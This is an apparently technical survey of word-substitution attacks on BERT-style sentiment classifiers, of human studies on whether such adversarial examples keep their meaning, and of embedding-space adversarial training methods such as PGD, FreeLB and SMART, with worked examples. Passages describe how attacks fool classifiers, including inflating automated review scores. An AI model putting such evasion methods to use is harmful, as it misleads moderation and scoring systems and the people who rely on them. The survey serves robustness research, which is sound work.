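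A part-of-speech filter doesn't check sentiment, so it accepts "baffling" for "riveting" and "bad" for "good". Grammar checkers don't check sentiment either, and they miss many grammatical errors. Chiang and Lee put an average of 4.37 wrong verb forms into each of 1,039 news texts, and LanguageTool, a common open-source checker, found 0.97 errors per text.

Because an attack tries many candidates and keeps any that pass the filters, it tends to find the filters' mistakes as well as the classifier's. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) proposes measuring this by attacking the filters directly. The filters are still better than no filters, since Hauser and colleagues found that raters accepted a substitution more often when its word or sentence similarity was higher.

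### What human raters decided

In the first check of TextFooler's output, Jin and colleagues reported that raters gave 92% of altered MR sentences the same label as the originals. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, there were only two raters. Later studies used more people.

| Study | Raters | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 10 per text, 100 texts per attack and dataset | Do the changes preserve the meaning? (1 to 5) | TextFooler 3.28, genetic attack 2.70 |
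| Hauser and colleagues | 10 per word pair, 100 pairs per attack | Does the replacement generally preserve the meaning? (1 to 7) | Pairs rated above 5: TextFooler 22%, PWWS 21%, BERT-Attack 4%, BAE 0% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | 378 in all, each labelling five altered and five original texts | Is the text positive or negative? | Correct labels: 71.9% of altered texts, 88.8% of originals |

Hauser and colleagues also showed raters another 100 substitutions per attack with the surrounding words. The share rated above 5 was 24% for TextFooler, 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. PWWS probably does worse in context because WordNet supplies synonyms for every sense of a word. From these ratings they estimated how many complete attacks preserve the meaning:

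$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, q^{\,i}$$

Here *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that change *i* words, and *q* is the share of single substitutions that raters accept. If *q* is 0.24, a text with three changed words has a 1.4% chance of being valid. The estimated share of successful attacks that are valid is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE. They therefore claim that 96% to 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning.

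This extrapolates from single words and treats the changes in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that the assumption favours the attacks, since readers are less likely to accept several changes together. The bigger problem for sentiment is that replacing "ride" with "motorbike" counts as a failure even though the opinion doesn't depend on that word.

For the same attack, asking people for a text's label gives a very different result from asking how well its meaning was preserved. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, people labelled 85.9% of TextFooler's texts correctly, which is not significantly below the figure for the originals, but they rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.47 out of 4 on average. TextFooler often damages what a review says while leaving it recognisably favourable or unfavourable.

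People chose the original label much less often for texts altered by other attacks, at 74.8% for PWWS, 71.1% for BERT-Attack and 55.4% for BAE, the last of which is close to guessing. Dyrmishi and colleagues conclude that people would put 28% of altered texts in a different class, but people also mislabelled 11% of the originals, so the alterations account for about 17 points. The texts had at most 50 words, and the study sampled small and large alterations evenly, so the proportions could differ for long reviews or for an attack's usual output.

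The wording of the question can also change raters' answers. Morris and colleagues avoided asking whether two texts are "similar", because people tend to say yes when most of the words match. In a trial by Hauser and colleagues, many raters agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, until the instructions explained that a replacement word fitting the same context was not enough.

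More recent studies outside film and business reviews also report low rates. For financial sentiment, *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) reports that 59% of one attack's examples and 50% of another's kept their label in a small test. It warns against comparing such rates across papers, because instructions, raters and datasets differ. In shared tasks on misinformation, raters judged whether examples preserved the original meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that 11% did. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025) reports 7%, with 63% changing the meaning and 30% nonsensical. Nearly all the examples in the second sample targeted an adversarially trained RoBERTa. Attacks may have to alter a sentence's meaning more often to fool a defended model, in which case tests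 that don't filter out such examples would understate how well the defence works.

Even people find it hard to write valid examples. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people altered film reviews under strict instructions to keep them valid. Independent raters found that only 58% of the versions that fooled the classifier had kept their sentiment.

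### Is BERT robust to valid changes?

Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's filters until raters agreed, on average, that the altered sentences preserved the original meaning. They raised the word-vector threshold to 0.9, set a sentence-similarity threshold of 0.98 and added the grammar checker LanguageTool. The average meaning rating rose to between 3.94 and 4.18 out of 5, while the attack's success rate against BERT fell from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR, from 85.0% to 13.9% on IMDB and from 93.2% to 5.3% on Yelp. The word-vector threshold caused most of the drop, since the success rate on MR was 52.9% without it.

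Hauser and colleagues object that such strict limits also exclude many substitutions that raters accept. With thresholds of 0.8 for words and 0.90 for sentences, they measured an attack success rate of 11% on Yelp. Lowering the word threshold to 0.7 raised the success rate to 25%. The claim that BERT is robust therefore fits the first setting much better than the second. No one has shown which setting best matches readers' judgements of sentiment, as opposed to meaning.

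### How Adversarial GLUE filtered its examples

People building a benchmark can check every example by hand instead of choosing a threshold. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, had people do this for five GLUE tasks, including SST-2. They attacked three models (BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models) and kept only the examples that fooled all three. They then removed word-level examples with more than 15% of the words changed. For attacks that rewrite whole sentences, they kept the versions most similar to the originals.

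The remaining examples went to paid raters. Each candidate first labelled 20 ordinary examples, seeing the correct answer after each, and had to get at least 85% right to qualify. Five qualified raters then labelled every altered text. Wang and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of the five gave it the original label.

On SST-2, TextFooler's average success rate against the three models was 95.4% before filtering, but only 9.0% when counting just the examples that survived it. In Wang and colleagues' breakdown, automatic filters removed 60% to 80% of the examples for failing to fool all three models or for changing too many words. Human raters then rejected 50% to 70% of the examples they saw, 30% to 40% for lack of agreement and another 20% to 30% because the majority chose a different label. These figures don't support Wang and colleagues' claim, repeated in *Human-in-the-Loop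 Generation of Adversarial Texts* (2024), that around 90% of examples from most attacks either change the meaning or mislead human raters.

Raters agreed more on unfiltered SST-2 examples altered with misspellings (TextBugger, 0.50) than on those altered with synonyms (TextFooler, 0.20), on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Readers can usually work out what a misspelled word was meant to be, but a wrong synonym may leave the opinion unclear.

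The filtering makes the labels more reliable but also favors harder examples. BERT and RoBERTa score badly on Adversarial GLUE partly because its makers chose examples that fool models of these types, so the scores don't show how often an attack on a new review would succeed. The benchmark's handwritten examples and its texts with irrelevant additions, such as random web links, did not go through this round of rating.

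### Two costs of invalid examples

Invalid examples make a classifier look weaker than it is. Suppose, as in the earlier example, an attack turns 820 of 920 correct answers into errors, and raters then find that 30% of the 820 altered texts have lost their sentiment. Only 574 real errors remain, and the attack's success rate falls from 89% to 62%. The corrected rate may be too low, because the attack stopped at its first success on each text and might have found a valid version if a better filter had rejected the invalid one. Applying the filter during the search, as Morris and colleagues did, avoids this problem.

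Invalid examples also add wrong labels to the training data. A model trained on the "baffling" and "sappy" review under its original label learns to classify it as positive. Morris and colleagues added 7,382 TextFooler examples to one copy of the MR training set and 825 examples from their stricter attack to another. Over five runs each, the TextFooler examples slightly reduced accuracy on ordinary text, while the stricter ones slightly improved it. Quality may not be the only cause, because the TextFooler set was about nine times as large. Neither set made BERT significantly more robust.

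### Whether an attack has to go unnoticed

Some papers, including *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023), also require that readers not notice the alteration. Current attacks often fail this requirement. In a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, people judged 60% of altered texts to be computer-altered, compared with 21% of originals. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that noticeably altered texts pose little threat where people read them, since fake news or a phishing email fails if it looks machine-made.

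The opposing view is that many attackers have no reason to hide their changes. Morris and colleagues give the example of someone sharing an illegal PDF. The people who download it know that someone has altered the file and don't mind, as long as the meaning survives. Similarly, a company that wants to raise an automated average of review scores needs to fool only the software, so clumsy wording doesn't matter if nobody reads the reviews. Readers of a dishonest review also have no original to compare it with.

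Requiring changes to be imperceptible makes sense when a person, such as a moderator or customer, will read the text before acting on it. The requirement is too strict when a system scores text that nobody reads, because a test that excludes awkward sentences would miss attacks that work. For training, *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, accepts noticeable errors if the purpose is to make the model more robust. In all these cases the label must still be right, since otherwise there is no model error to measure or correct. Embedding-space adversarial training produces no sentence for a rater to check, so whether the label stays correct depends on keeping the perturbation radius small enough.

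## Training on perturbed embeddings, step by step

For each batch of labelled texts, embedding-space adversarial training finds a small shift in the embeddings that raises the loss, then adjusts the model's weights to lower the loss at the shifted embeddings. Published methods differ in how they find the shift, how they limit its size and which loss they minimise.

### One gradient step

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, brought the method from images to text. They used an LSTM, but the calculation is the same for a transformer. They join the embeddings of all the words in a text into one long vector *s* and compute the shift

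$$r = -\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}, \qquad g = \nabla_s \log p(y \mid s; \hat\theta)$$

The gradient *g* points in the direction that raises the correct label's probability fastest, so the minus sign gives the direction that lowers it fastest. Dividing *g* by its length and multiplying by ε makes the shift *r* exactly ε long. The hat on θ means training treats the weights as constants while computing the shift. The model then trains on the sum of the ordinary loss and the loss at *s* + *r*.

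A model could weaken the effect of the perturbations by enlarging its embeddings, without becoming a better classifier. Suppose a classifier reads a single word with the embedding (0.2, 0.1), multiplies it by the weights (3, 4) and gets a score of 1.0, where a score above zero means "positive". The weights have length 5, so the worst shift of length 0.15 lowers the score by 0.75, to 0.25. If the embedding were ten times as large and the weights ten times as small, the score would still be 1.0, but the same shift would lower it only to 0.925.

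Miyato and colleagues prevent this by normalising the embedding of each word *k*:

$$\bar v_k = \frac{v_k - \mathrm{E}(v)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(v)}}, \qquad \mathrm{E}(v) = \sum_j f_j v_j, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(v) = \sum_j f_j\,(v_j - \mathrm{E}(v))^2$$

Here *f*ⱼ is the frequency of word *j* in the training texts. Multiplying every embedding by ten leaves the normalised values unchanged, so scaling up the embeddings does not reduce the effect of a perturbation of fixed size.

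The direction of the shift matters as much as its length. In BERT, the embeddings of a sentence with 25 word pieces contain 19,200 numbers. With that many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, so a random shift typically has less than 1% of the first-order effect of a gradient shift of the same length. In Miyato and colleagues' experiments on IMDB, every form of adversarial training gave a lower test error than every form of random noise. With ordinary training or random noise, "bad" was among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in the embedding table. Adversarial training encourages the model to separate such pairs, because it trains the model to keep the same label after a short shift from "good" towards "bad".

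Miyato et al. (2017) proposed the method only to make the classifier generalise better. They did not intend it as a defence, because a shifted embedding matches no word and they assumed that an attacker could not reach the embedding layer.

### Several steps with PGD

A single step works well if the loss changes roughly linearly within the radius. In a deep network the gradient may point elsewhere after a short move, so projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues made standard for images in 2018, recomputes it after each step. With *X* for the matrix of embeddings and δ for the shift, one step is

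$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|_F \le \epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|_F}\right), \qquad g(\delta_t) = \nabla_\delta L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

The Frobenius norm, marked F, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so it measures the length of the shift over the whole sentence. There is no minus sign here because *g* is now the gradient of the loss. Π is the projection, which shortens the shift to length ε if it is longer than ε. The algorithm runs as follows for each batch.

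1. Set the shift to zero or to small random values.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the shifted embeddings.
3. Move the shift a distance α along the gradient.
4. If the shift is longer than ε, multiply it by ε divided by its length.
5. Repeat from the second step until the shift has moved *K* times.
6. Update the weights to lower the loss at the final shift.

PGD therefore minimises *L*(*f*(*X* + δ_K), *y*), the loss at the last perturbation. *PlugAT* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) defines it this way. Building the perturbation takes *K* forward and backward passes through the network, and updating the weights takes one more.

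### FreeLB

The backward pass that gives the gradient for the shift can also give the gradient for the weights at almost no extra cost. PGD ignores the weight gradients until the final pass. FreeLB ("free large-batch"), which Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, designed for fine-tuning transformers, saves them all, averages them and updates the weights once. In effect it minimises

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{t=0}^{K-1} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta_t),\,y\big)$$

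The sum runs from the initial shift to δ_{K−1}. The published pseudocode also computes δ_K but doesn't use it in training, so FreeLB with *K* steps needs *K* passes instead of PGD's *K* + 1.

Zhu and colleagues describe the result as training on a batch *K* times as large, in which each sentence appears with *K* different shifts. FreeAT, an older method, also reuses the backward pass, but it updates the weights after every step, so each new shift comes from a gradient computed with weights that have since changed. FreeLB avoids this by keeping the weights fixed until all the steps are finished.

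### A worked example

This example reuses the one-word classifier with weights (3, 4), embedding (0.2, 0.1) and a positive label. Its loss is the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−score)). The shift starts at zero, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.15.

The gradient of the loss at the original embedding is (−0.81, −1.08), or (−0.6, −0.8) after dividing by its length. The first step therefore shifts the embedding by (−0.06, −0.08). The second would bring the total shift to (−0.12, −0.16), which has length 0.20, so the projection multiplies it by 0.75.

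| Steps taken | Shift | Shifted embedding | Score | Positive probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0.20, 0.10) | 1.00 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 1 | (−0.06, −0.08) | (0.14, 0.02) | 0.50 | 0.622 | 0.474 |
| 2 | (−0.09, −0.12) | (0.11, −0.02) | 0.25 | 0.562 | 0.576 |

Two-step PGD trains on the last loss, 0.576, while two-step FreeLB trains on the average of the first two losses, 0.394. FreeLB therefore never trains on the last shift, which is the most harmful.

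The two methods also change the weights differently. With a learning rate of 1, one update of ordinary training gives the weights (3.054, 4.027), FreeLB gives (3.053, 4.017) and PGD gives (3.048, 3.991). Only PGD lowers the second weight, because its shift changed the second number in the embedding from 0.10 to −0.02. The model learns to rely less on evidence that a shift within the radius can reverse. FreeLB has a weaker effect, raising the second weight by less than ordinary training does.

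Comparing PGD and FreeLB at the same *K* therefore also compares a stronger attack with a weaker one. Zhu and colleagues gave both methods the same step size and number of steps, and FreeLB was more accurate on ordinary text. They also measured how much the loss of a trained RoBERTa could rise when they shifted embeddings within a small radius. On three tasks, none of them sentiment, the median rise was smallest after FreeLB training, but the standard deviations were at least six times the medians, which weakens this evidence. On one task, PGD's median rise was about twenty times that of ordinary training, but its loss on unshifted sentences was also far higher, so the settings may have been wrong for that task.

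FreeLB's settings for SST-2 make it a mild attack. The radius ε is 0.6, the step size is 0.1 and the number of steps *K* is two. FreeLB starts from random values, drawn uniformly between −ε and ε and divided by the square root of the number of entries, so the initial shift is about 0.35 long. It takes only one gradient step before the last shift used in training. That shift is about 0.36 long, well within the radius, so the projection has no effect. The shift is mostly noise, but the gradient step causes nearly all the harm. With the same *K* and ε, PGD that starts from zero and takes large steps is a much stronger attack. FreeLB++, a variant from *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), uses a larger radius and more steps.

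Zhu and colleagues call their embedding attack "strictly stronger" than an attack on text, because it can produce inputs that no sentence can. This is true only if the radius ε is large enough to include the replacements a real attacker would use. If the embedding of "comical" lies further than ε from that of "funny", training never covers that swap. Zhu and colleagues, like Miyato and colleagues, aimed to improve accuracy on ordinary text rather than security, so neither group tuned its default settings for robustness to word substitution.

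### Comparing two predictions instead of using the label

PGD and FreeLB ask whether the shifted text still gets the correct label. Another family of methods asks whether the shifted text gets the same prediction as the original. Miyato and colleagues tested this too, under the name virtual adversarial training. It adds the penalty

$$\mathrm{KL}\big[\,p(\cdot \mid s;\hat\theta)\;\|\;p(\cdot \mid s+r;\theta)\,\big]$$

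where the KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and is zero when they are equal. In the worked example, the two-step shift moves the positive probability from 0.731 to 0.562, which gives a penalty of 0.061. The penalty doesn't use the label, so the method can also train on unlabelled reviews, of which IMDB has 50,000.

Finding the shift takes more care without a label, because at a shift of zero the two predictions are equal, so the penalty is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The algorithm therefore adds a small random shift first and computes the gradient there. Close to zero, the penalty rises about equally in opposite directions, so a single gradient step moves further towards whichever side the random shift fell on. In the worked example, half of all random starts would raise the score to 1.75 instead of lowering it to 0.25. In those cases, training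 would penalise the model for becoming more confident in the correct label.

Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, applied a similar penalty to the fine-tuning of BERT and RoBERTa. They minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\,\ell\big(f(x_i),y_i\big) + \lambda_s \max_{\|\tilde x_i - x_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \ell_s\big(f(\tilde x_i),f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second, ℓₛ, is the sum of the KL divergences in both directions, which would be 0.127 for the shift in the worked example. The infinity norm limits the change to each number in the embeddings separately, here to 0.00001. The weight λₛ is 1, 3 or 5. SMART takes one step from a random start.

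SMART also adds a non-adversarial penalty that discourages each update from moving the model's predictions on the training texts too far from those of a running average of its earlier versions. This penalty is meant to preserve what the model learned in pre-training, and part of any gain from SMART may come from it rather than from the embedding shifts.

TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, developed for images, has a similar loss but starts from a theory of robust errors. A classifier fails on a text under attack either because it was wrong already, or because it was right but a shift within ε changes the label. The robust error is the sum of these two shares, which they call the natural error and the boundary error. For labels *Y* of +1 or −1, a score *f* and a loss φ such as the logistic, TRADES minimises

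$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\phi\big(f(X)\,Y\big) + \max_{\|X'-X\|\le\epsilon} \phi\big(f(X)\,f(X')/\lambda\big)\Big]$$

The first term reduces the natural error. The second is small when the classifier gives the original and perturbed inputs scores that have the same sign and are far from zero. With more than two labels, the second term becomes a KL divergence, as in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020).

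Zhang and colleagues use a constructed example to show why accuracy and robustness can conflict. Inputs lie on a line cut into strips of width ε, with alternating labels. A classifier that labels every unshifted input correctly has a robust error of 100%, because a shift of length ε can move any point into a strip with the other label. A classifier that always answers "positive" has learned nothing, but its robust error is only 50%, the same as its error without shifts. Sentiment data would behave like this only if texts with opposite opinions lay within ε of each other.

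A larger λₛ in SMART gives more weight to consistency, while a larger λ in the TRADES formula weakens the second term and favours accuracy on unshifted inputs. Copying a value from one method to the other would therefore reverse its intended effect.

Losses with and without labels differ most on texts that the classifier gets wrong. PGD pushes the shifted version towards the correct label. A consistency term instead pushes it towards the wrong prediction the model has already made, and leaves the ordinary loss to correct both. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, compared the two approaches in the simplest possible model, a line with one weight, fitted by least squares. If the inputs and outputs average zero and *m* is the mean squared input, their formulas for a fixed shift δ reduce to

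$$\theta_{\text{PGD}} = \frac{\theta_0}{1+\delta^2/2m}, \qquad \theta_{\text{consistency}} = \frac{\theta_0}{1+\delta^2/m}$$

where θ₀ is the weight without adversarial training. Both methods shrink the weight, but for small shifts the consistency loss shrinks it twice as much. In their simulation, PGD's estimates varied less from run to run, while the consistency loss came closer to the true weight when the data were noisy. They took this as a sign that PGD would be more robust. A model with one weight and no words is weak evidence for what happens in BERT, and the prediction needs the attacks on real classifiers that they went on to run.

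### Shifts for individual tokens

FreeLB draws a new random shift for every sentence, although a word like "funny" may be vulnerable in much the same direction in every review. *TAVAT* (Li and Qiu, 2020) keeps a table of shifts, one for each word piece in the vocabulary. When "funny" appears in a batch, its shift starts from the stored value, and after *K* steps the result replaces that value. The table is as large as the model's embedding table. The pseudocode doesn't specify which result to store when a word piece appears several times in a batch, as "the" nearly always does.

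TAVAT also controls how the shift is distributed over the sentence. It first normalises the gradient of each token separately, which on its own would move "a" as far as "funny". It then multiplies each token's shift by

$$n^i = \frac{\|\eta^i\|_F}{\max_j \|\eta^j\|_F}$$

where ηⁱ is the shift of token *i*. The token with the longest shift keeps all of it, while one with a shift half as long keeps only half. A final projection limits the shift over the whole sentence to ε. Li and Qiu add an ordinary FreeLB shift with its own limit of ε, so the two together can be up to 2ε long. A radius for TAVAT therefore allows up to twice the movement that the same radius allows for FreeLB.

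The equations in their paper divide the whole updated shift by the length of the gradient, while the pseudocode divides only the gradient. The pseudocode must be the intended version, because under the equations a small gradient would greatly enlarge the shift accumulated so far, and the step size would no longer determine how far the shift moves.

### Constraints on what the layers represent

InfoBERT adds conditions on the information that passes through the model. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *InfoBERT*, maximise

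$$I(Y;T) \;-\; n\beta \sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;T_i) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{j=1}^{M} I(T_{k_j};Z)$$

*I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. *X*ᵢ is a word, *T*ᵢ its embedding, *Y* the label and *Z* the final vector at the opening marker, and β and γ set the weight of each condition. Maximising the first term amounts to minimising the ordinary loss. The second term limits how much each embedding reveals about the exact word, so that swapping the word should have less effect. The third strengthens the link between *Z* and *M* selected "anchored" words. Exact mutual information requires too much computation, so the algorithm uses bounds on each term. The conditions work with ordinary training as well as with embedding shifts.

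To select the anchored words, the algorithm calculates the gradient once, sorts the words by the size of the gradient at their embeddings, and keeps, for example, those between the 50th and 80th percentile. Wang and colleagues reason that words with larger gradients are too easy to attack, and that words with smaller ones, such as stop words, carry little information. This makes less sense for sentiment. In "a warm and quietly funny film", if the gradients rank the words as TextFooler's deletions did earlier, the anchored words would be "quietly" and "film", leaving out "warm" and "funny", which express the opinion. The ordinary loss still uses those two words, and the experiments covered inference and question answering, so it is unclear how much leaving them out matters for reviews.

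Contrastive training works on the summary vector alone. Pan, Hang and colleagues (2021), in *Improved Text Classification via Contrastive Adversarial Training*, shift the embedding table itself, so every occurrence of a word in the batch moves in the same way. A batch of *N* reviews then gives 2*N* summary vectors, one original and one shifted for each review. The contrastive loss, *L*_ctr, is small when each vector is closer to its partner than to the other 2*N* − 2. The full loss is

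$$L = \frac{1-\lambda}{2}\big(L_{\text{clean}} + L_{\text{shifted}}\big) + \lambda L_{\text{ctr}}$$

The contrastive term ignores labels, so it also pushes apart two positive reviews, which is a drawback for sentiment classification. *Improving Gradient-based Adversarial Training for Text Classification by Contrastive Learning and Auto-Encoder* (2021) proposes a similar method and an alternative that trains the model to reconstruct the original tokens from the perturbed representation.

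The methods so far judge a shift by its effect on the output. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Adversarial Training on Contextualized Language Representation*, found that such a shift sometimes fools only the output layer and barely changes the vectors that the encoder passes to it. On HellaSWAG, a commonsense reasoning task, PGD shifts changed the encoder's vectors no more than random noise did, and training on them reduced accuracy. Their method, CreAT, therefore chooses the shift that maximises

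$$D\big[q(y \mid x),\,p(y \mid x+\delta)\big] - \tau\,S\big[h(x),\,h(x+\delta)\big]$$

*D* is the divergence between the correct label and the prediction, *h* is the encoder's output, *S* is the cosine similarity and τ is a weight. With τ = 0, this is ordinary PGD. CreAT then trains half on the original text and half on the shifted version. On SST-2, ordinary PGD shifts already changed the encoder's vectors a good deal, and training on those shifts raised accuracy. The weakness that CreAT corrects therefore seems less serious for sentiment than for reasoning tasks.

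PlugAT leaves the trained classifier unchanged. Zheng and colleagues add trainable vectors to the input and to each attention layer, and train only these vectors on the adversarial examples. The vectors have 9.1% as many parameters as BERT. The search for a shift also stops when training on that shift would hurt performance on the original text. To check this, PlugAT compares the weight gradients of the losses on the original and shifted text. If they point in broadly opposite directions, it returns to the previous shift. In the worked example, the gradients at the original and at the second shift still point in largely the same direction, so PlugAT would accept the second shift.

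### Choices that change the result

**Which losses go into the sum.** Papers differ in what they call "PGD". Zheng and colleagues train on the last shifted loss alone, while Altinisik and colleagues add the ordinary loss. The numbers below all come from the worked example.

| What the model minimises | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.313 |
| FreeLB, two steps | 0.394 |
| Ordinary loss plus the SMART penalty (λₛ = 1) at the same shift | 0.440 |
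| Half ordinary, half last shifted loss | 0.445 |
| Last shifted loss alone | 0.576 |
| Ordinary loss plus last shifted loss | 0.889 |

The half-and-half loss and the loss in the last row combine the same terms in the same proportions and differ only in scale. The version without the ordinary loss is a different objective, and training on it does less to keep the model accurate on unaltered text.

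To shift the embeddings, Miyato and colleagues subtract the gradient because it is the gradient of a log-probability. Pan and colleagues print the same minus sign in front of the gradient of the loss, which would make the text easier to classify. In the worked example, this would raise the score to 1.75 and lower the loss to 0.160. An implementation should check that the shift increases the loss.

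The same radius ε allows very different amounts of movement depending on what it limits. FreeLB limits the length of the shift over the whole sentence, InfoBERT's definition of an adversarial example limits the length of each word's shift, and SMART limits each number in the shift. The table shows the greatest total length of the shift for a sentence of 25 word pieces in BERT with ε = 0.1.

| Limit applies to | Greatest total length |
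|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 0.1 |
| Each word piece | 0.5 |
| Each number | 13.9 |

For the same sentence, SMART's radius of 0.00001 per number allows a perturbation with a total length of about 0.0014, roughly 1/400 of FreeLB's 0.6 on SST-2. A limit per sentence is stricter for longer texts. Spread evenly, a shift of 0.6 moves each of 25 word pieces by 0.12, but each of 256 by only 0.04. If code mistakenly computes the norm over a whole batch, all the reviews in it share a single radius.

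**Padding.** Texts in a batch have to be equally long, so software fills the shorter ones with padding tokens, which the model ignores. FreeLB's pseudocode doesn't mention them. If 25 word pieces sit in a row of 128 positions and the random start covers the whole row, the real words receive only 44% of its length. The part that falls on padding has no effect, but it still counts towards the radius if the norm includes it. Setting the shift to zero at padded positions and leaving them out of the norm solves both problems. The implementer also has to decide whether to shift the embedding of the opening marker, which the algorithm does by default even though an attacker can't edit that token.

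**Dropout.** During training, dropout sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero. If the choice, called the dropout mask, changes between steps, each gradient comes from a slightly different network, and the final shift may not harm the network that trains on it. Zhu and colleagues therefore keep the same mask for all *K* steps. With RoBERTa, this raised the median score from 87.1 to 88.1 on one task, from 69.3 to 71.1 on another and from 90.9 to 91.4 on a third. These gains are modest compared with the variation between five runs, and none of the tasks was sentiment classification. The theoretical reason for reusing the mask is stronger than the measured evidence, and reusing it takes no extra computation. Miyato and colleagues applied dropout to the embeddings themselves and got the best results when they added the shift afterwards, so that dropout couldn't erase part of it.

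FreeLB doesn't normalise the embeddings, so in principle the model could weaken the perturbations by making its embeddings larger, which Miyato and colleagues prevented with normalisation. The risk is probably small in fine-tuning, because a few passes at a low learning rate hardly change the scale of pre-trained embeddings. DeBERTa, a later encoder, came with a form of virtual adversarial training that does perturb normalised embeddings.

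### Variants from 2025 and 2026

Recent papers mostly reuse these algorithms. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) uses PGD, FreeLB, InfoBERT and TAVAT as baselines. *A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) uses the single normalised step from 2016 with a radius of 0.01. *Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2026) follows the 2019 settings for its FreeLB baseline, except that it takes three steps on every dataset, whereas Zhu and colleagues used two for SST-2.

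Some papers change where the shift is applied or which weights are trained on it. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) combines adversarial training with parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small part of the model. In a single step, it moves every number in the embeddings by 0.0001, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. *Where to Defend?* (2026), which studies systems that transmit the meaning of a message over a noisy channel, applies PGD to the embeddings, to the encoder's output or to both. Its step size of 1 is deliberately larger than its radius of 0.3, so each step pushes the numbers straight to the limit. Neither paper shows that its variant makes a sentiment classifier more robust to altered text.

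Saving compute is a common reason to choose a simpler method. *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026), a competition entry on formal logic, reports the same score of 57.53 for a system with FreeLB and one with a KL consistency loss, and it dropped FreeLB when moving to a larger model. The review *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes regularisers such as virtual adversarial training as usually needing less compute than adversarial training, but possibly less effective against targeted attacks. Virtual adversarial training needs an extra pass to find its shift and another to train on it, so it takes less compute than PGD with many steps, but not less than the single step of Miyato and colleagues.

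## Choosing the perturbation size: robustness against clean accuracy

A radius that is too small leaves the classifier about as easy to attack as before, and one that is too large makes it worse at classifying ordinary reviews. Researchers disagree about how wide the range of radii that avoids both problems is. One group made BERT much more robust with larger perturbations and lost no clean accuracy on film reviews. Another could hardly make BERT more robust without making it less accurate.

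### Why small shifts can help on ordinary text

For a small radius, the worst loss inside it is roughly the ordinary loss plus a penalty:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L(X+\delta) \;\approx\; L(X) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_X L(X)\|$$

The penalty is large when a small change in the embeddings would change the loss a lot, so training favours classifiers whose output changes slowly around the training texts. Suppose an actor's name happens to appear mostly in favourable reviews. Ordinary training may give the name a large weight, which improves predictions on the training set but worsens them on reviews of new films. Large weights increase the penalty, so training keeps mainly the cues that lower the loss on many reviews.

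The one-weight model that Altinisik and colleagues analysed shows how perturbation can go from helping to harming. Their formula for PGD multiplies the fitted weight by 1/(1 + δ²/2*m*), where *m* is the mean squared input. Suppose the true weight is 0.5, *m* is 1, and the fitted weight is right on average but has a variance of 0.05 across samples.

| Shift δ | Fitted weight multiplied by | Expected squared error of the weight |
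|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.050 |
| 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.042 |
| 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.075 |

Shrinking the weight a little removes more random error than it adds bias. Shrinking it by half makes it plainly wrong.

Zhu and colleagues, who developed FreeLB, offer a different explanation. They cite a theorem by which a method whose output doesn't change under *T* transformations of its input may have a generalisation error up to √*T* times smaller. FreeLB uses two versions of each SST-2 sentence, so by this theorem its error could be at most 1.41 times smaller, and might not be smaller at all.

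### How much accuracy FreeLB gained

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on the GLUE version of SST-2 with five random seeds. Median accuracy on the development set was 96.56% with ordinary fine-tuning and 96.79% with FreeLB. The difference is two sentences out of 872, which is no larger than the spread between runs. Zhu and colleagues also list the best radius and step size they found for each task. If they chose these on the same development set, the comparison is biased towards FreeLB. On GLUE's hidden test set, FreeLB raised BERT-base's accuracy from 93.5% to 93.6%.

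Other tasks gained more. The score on CoLA, a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, rose from 67.57 to 71.12. CoLA has only 8,500 training examples, and small datasets are easier to overfit, so this fits the idea that small shifts reduce overfitting. But a paraphrase task with 3,700 examples gained only 0.7 points, so the gains don't consistently grow as datasets shrink.

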